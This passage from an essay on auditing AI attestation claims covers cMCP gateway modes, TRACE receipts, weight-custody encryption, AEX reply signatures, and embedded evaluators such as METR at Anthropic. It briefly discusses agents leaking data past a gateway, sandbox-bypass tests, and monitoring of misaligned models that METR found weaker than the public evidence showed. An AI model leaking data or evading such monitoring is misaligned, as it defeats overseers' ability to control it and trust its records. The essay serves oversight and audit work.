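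The company's statements about trust differ in the same way. Enterprise AI World's *OPAQUE Unveils OPAQUE 3.0 Delivering an Agent Governance Toolkit with Verifiable Identity* repeats OPAQUE's claim that a regulator can check its receipts without trusting OPAQUE or the operator. Siddique writes that verifiable evidence narrows the set of parties one has to trust but "does not reduce that set to nobody". His version is more accurate, and an IETF draft on credentials for attested machines likewise lists trust in the verifier as a requirement of remote attestation.

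Settings can also defeat the claim without making any signature invalid. PyPI's *cMCP* describes three modes:

| Mode | When the rules forbid a request |
|---|---|
| Enforcing (the default) | The gateway blocks it |
| Advisory | The gateway logs the decision and lets the request through |
| Silent | The gateway neither logs nor blocks it |

The mode is set outside the rules, so the digest of the rules is the same in all three modes. An auditor who compared only that digest with the approved value would find a match even if the gateway had blocked nothing. The sample TRACE record has a separate field for the mode, and the auditor has to check that field as well. The project's quick-start instructions set the mode to advisory, which is sensible for a first trial but easy to forget afterwards.

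The gateway can also run without protected hardware. According to AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, a later description from the project, receipts in this software mode carry a signature but no hardware proof. In the June version, automatic detection could fall back to software if it found no suitable chip. The newer version will not start in that case unless someone has switched on development mode. The project has also qualified its June claim that the network provider sees only encrypted traffic, adding that this depends on how the gateway sends data out. The project deserves credit for these corrections, but anyone relying on the June text should read the new one.

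### Dates, gaps and interested parties

By default, cMCP accepts a hardware report for 24 hours. That is probably fine for a payroll agent, but less so if someone changes the machine's software every few hours. The dates in the sample record seem inconsistent. Its time of issue converts to 23 June 2025, but the address of its entry in the public log contains the date 23 June 2026. The model's version number also looks like a date in October 2025, some months after the record's time of issue. These mismatches do no harm here because the record is only an illustration with shortened digests, but in a real record they would be a reason to ask for an explanation.

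The signature may also become less secure over time. The sample's public key uses P-256, the elliptic curve that cryptographers came to distrust in December, and cMCP signs with Ed25519, which uses a curve of about the same size. The makers foresaw the general problem. Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, said in the announcement that the institute is contributing post-quantum protection so that records stay trustworthy for as long as companies keep them.

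Coverage is the largest gap. On the cMCP page, the developers ask what would stop an agent from leaking a customer's data, and continue, "If a regulator asks, could you prove it didn't?" The record can show that no forbidden request went through the gateway, but this proves that nothing leaked only if the agent had no other way to send data out. The newer description lists an experimental sandbox meant to confine the agent, along with tests of ways to bypass it, so the developers seem well aware of this condition. An auditor would also need to know how many sessions took place, ideally from the logs of the tools the agent used.

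AMD and Intel stand to gain from TRACE because they sell the chips it depends on. Intel may also have a stake in OPAQUE, since Intel's investment arm carries the announcement of the company's latest funding round on its own site (Intel Capital's *OPAQUE Raises $24M Series B at $300M Valuation*). These interests don't make the format bad, but they do mean that the support of five organisations doesn't amount to five independent opinions. OPAQUE keeps the evidence format open and charges for vouching for the evidence, and Siddique concedes that a format can drift towards the needs of its largest implementer.

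Neutral governance should help, although its details were unsettled at first. The Linux Foundation's release named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition. Sources also differ on the founders. The Technology Innovation Institute (2026) describes Microsoft as a supporter rather than a founding collaborator.

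A call that appears in a tool's own log but not in the TRACE record would disprove the claim. The announcement cites no outside attempt to find such a call and, unlike the charter of the IETF's group on attested TLS, does not mention formal analysis. It cites nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, which measure interest. Siddique reports that the project has checked its verifying software against one genuine report each from an AMD machine and an Intel machine. That is a useful test of the software, but not of whether the record of a session is complete.

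### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE released a second standard, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own servers. A bank might need to do this because its records are confidential, while the developer fears that someone at the bank will copy the weights. "WCM protects the model from the customer," Siddique says in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026). The claim to audit is that the weights can be decrypted only on a machine that meets the developer's conditions.

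The model weights arrive encrypted. The program that will run them requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The server's hardware then signs a report that binds the challenge to the program's measurement and to a transport key specific to this launch. The broker checks that the certificates and signatures are valid, fresh and unrevoked. If every check passes, it sends the decryption key, encrypted so that only the attested program can open it.

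This design handles binding, freshness and revocation quite well, but its public demonstration gives little evidence about real hardware. As Pogorelec reports, the broker and the protected program both run in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying suite of 91 checks also uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Passing the suite shows that the code follows its own rules, such as refusing a key when a measurement doesn't match, but not that a real chip produced the measurement.

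OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Those runs answer part of the objection, but Microsoft and Google control the buildings that house the AMD and Intel servers, while WCM is meant for buildings that the customer controls.

An auditor needs to check the threat model because a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still inside the chip or an attacker has extracted it. The chipmakers exclude physical attacks. WCM is supposed to protect the AI model from the customer, but the customer owns the server and can open it, so the exclusion covers the customer's own physical attacks. TEE.fail provides independent evidence against the chips, though it did not test WCM. OPAQUE refers readers to research of this kind and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

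WCM should still stop a careless administrator or a single dishonest employee, which a contract alone cannot do. A developer with very valuable weights would be unwise to rely on it against a determined customer. The developer also has to trust the approved program not to write the weights elsewhere. It should ask what happens on a machine that already holds the key when the broker withdraws its approval. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique writes that an open format needs independent implementations, which would help show whether the specification is clear enough for outsiders to build from.

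### AEX and the advantage of a small claim

Guan (2026) makes a much smaller claim in *AEX*, which deals with "shadow APIs", unofficial services advertised as providing access to well-known models. He cites an audit that found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers. In that audit, 45.83 per cent of the endpoints tested failed a check of the model's identity.

AEX adds a signed object to a model's reply, binding the request that the user sent to the reply that the user received. Many services send replies in pieces, $C_1$ to $C_n$. Let $r$ be the digest of the user's request and $e$ the digest of the request after any declared rewriting, with $e = r$ if nobody rewrote it. Leaving out some fixed labels, the signer computes

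$$c_0 = H(r \,\|\, e), \qquad c_i = H\big(c_{i-1} \,\|\, H(i \,\|\, C_i)\big)$$

and signs the final value $c_n$ along with the digest of the request. If someone alters, drops or reorders a piece, or attaches the reply to another request, the user's own calculation gives a different value. Intermediaries may rewrite a request or a reply openly, in which case they add signed receipts that link the old version to the new one.

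Guan states in his introduction that AEX does not prove that a reply is true, that no hidden prompt exists or that the service used particular weights. He adds later that it doesn't prove an accepted rewriting was reasonable. If the signer is dishonest, the signature shows only that this signer signed. An auditor who compared the claim with the literal content of the data would find them almost identical. The few remaining premises are mainly that the key is secret, the algorithm is sound and the user trusts the right signer.

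AEX would expose a shadow API if users insisted on the official provider's signature, because a middleman who swaps the model cannot produce it. But its claim is too narrow to expose a provider who secretly swaps its own model, since that provider can validly sign every reply. AEX therefore suits researchers who are unsure whom they are dealing with better than regulators who suspect the provider. Users can choose to bind only some fields of the request, so an auditor has to check which ones. Guan has tested a prototype on simulated services. AEX's mandatory signature algorithm is Ed25519, whose future is as uncertain here as in cMCP.

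Siddique's caveats are about as candid as Guan's, but Guan puts his in the paper that makes the claim, while Siddique's are in the documentation. The Linux Foundation's release contains no caveats, and many more people will probably read it than the documentation. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, a public draft from an American research organisation, sets out its attackers and assumptions in a separate annex, so an auditor at least knows where to find the exclusions.

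### Where reference values come from

In the simplest case, the developer publishes the reference values. The model-signing format from OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, lists the digest of every file in a model's package, such as its weights, settings and datasets, under one signature. A verifier can take the expected digest of the weights from this list. The signature identifies who signed the list, so a regulator who distrusts the developer gets a fixed value to compare against, but no independent judgement of the weights.

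A build attestation also records where a file came from. ONNX, a project that maintains an open format for AI models, publishes attestations with its software. Users can use them to confirm that nobody has altered the package, that the project's own automated system built and published it, and that the signature is in a public log. The packages for TRACE and cMCP have similar attestations, which link each package to a particular version of the source code. Users still have to trust the system that built the package.

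Reproducible builds remove much of the need for that trust. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file, and therefore the same digest. A university, a competitor and a regulator could each compute the reference value and compare results. A dishonest developer would then have to put any malicious code into the published source, where others can read it, or corrupt a tool that all of them use. Much software is not reproducible because compilers record details such as dates and file locations. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says that two independent builds of its WCM software produced identical output across 5,948 files. This is the right kind of test, and it would be stronger evidence if someone with no tie to OPAQUE repeated it.

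Reproducibility shows which source code a program came from, but not whether the code is any good, so somebody has to read it. An independent reviewer can sign a statement that gives the digest and lists the properties they checked and those they did not. Listing what they did not check matters, since a thorough review of Meta's system by Trail of Bits missed the relay problem. If a developer won't publish its code, reviewers can read it under a confidentiality agreement, but then the public has to trust the reviewers.

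A model's weights usually have no equivalent, because rebuilding them would mean repeating the whole training run exactly. Gensyn has made this possible for one fairly small public model. For leading commercial models, the reference value will come from the developer, and an outsider can check only that the developer keeps using the same value.

### Assessors inside the companies

Checking some of the missing premises requires people who can ask questions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

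| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six staff | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | The assessors publish independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

People with such access could learn of failed tests that a signed result leaves out, or of engineers' doubts about a filter that the company calls reliable. They can also ask why a test doesn't cover a certain danger, and notice when nobody has a good answer.

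In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the safeguards. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An attested log could have shown that the monitoring software ran on every machine without giving any sign that the monitoring might be weak.

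In the same review, METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in the November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because it could help other developers move faster. That reason may be good, but outsiders then have to take METR's word for the conclusion, much as they take a chipmaker's word for a key.

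The steps for auditing an attestation also apply to an assessor's report. A reader should find out what the assessors could see, what the agreed scope left out and who could delay publication. A delay matters most if the company releases the model in the meantime. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these assessors work under agreements with the companies they assess, so an assessor that wants to keep its access has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

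Cryptography could help with some of this. If the company published a commitment to the full report along with the redacted version, a court or regulator that later obtained the full text could check that nobody had rewritten it. Assessors could also compare the logs they receive with roots that outside witnesses had already signed, though they would still have to judge what the logs mean.

### How much auditing is enough?

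Auditing every claim in full would take too long. If a full audit takes ten working days and a company issues 200 attested software releases a year, auditing all of them would take 2,000 working days, or about nine people working full time. A regulator overseeing twenty such companies would need about 180 full-time auditors, more than it is likely to get, and a journalist rarely has ten days to spend on one audit.

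An auditor does most of the work once per design. After the auditor has listed TRACE's premises and read its exclusions, later records mainly need checks for freshness, coverage and revocation, which software can do. The auditor needs to review the list again when the format, the threat model or the claim changes.

The remaining effort can follow the stakes. A signed record that an office agent booked the right meeting room hardly needs an audit. If a company uses an attestation to justify releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon, ten days is very little. For claims in between, a regulator could pick some at random for a full audit. If it picks 5 per cent, a company that makes 40 false claims in a year has a chance of

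$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 87\%$$

that the regulator will examine at least one of them. A single false claim would usually escape, as with random checks of training steps, so random picks suit frequent, fairly small claims and not the rare ones that matter most. The regulator also has to judge the stakes itself, because a company that could choose the category would have a reason to call everything routine.

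Outside tests can take less work than a full audit. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes a November 2026 case involving "zero data retention", a promise by AI services not to keep what users send. The security firm Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several providers, including for requests covered by that promise. Dragos apparently used canary tokens, planted markers that alert their owner when someone opens them. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, then removed 125 endpoints from the list of those eligible for zero-data-retention requests. A test like this can refute the promise but cannot confirm it, because a provider may keep a copy and never open the marker.
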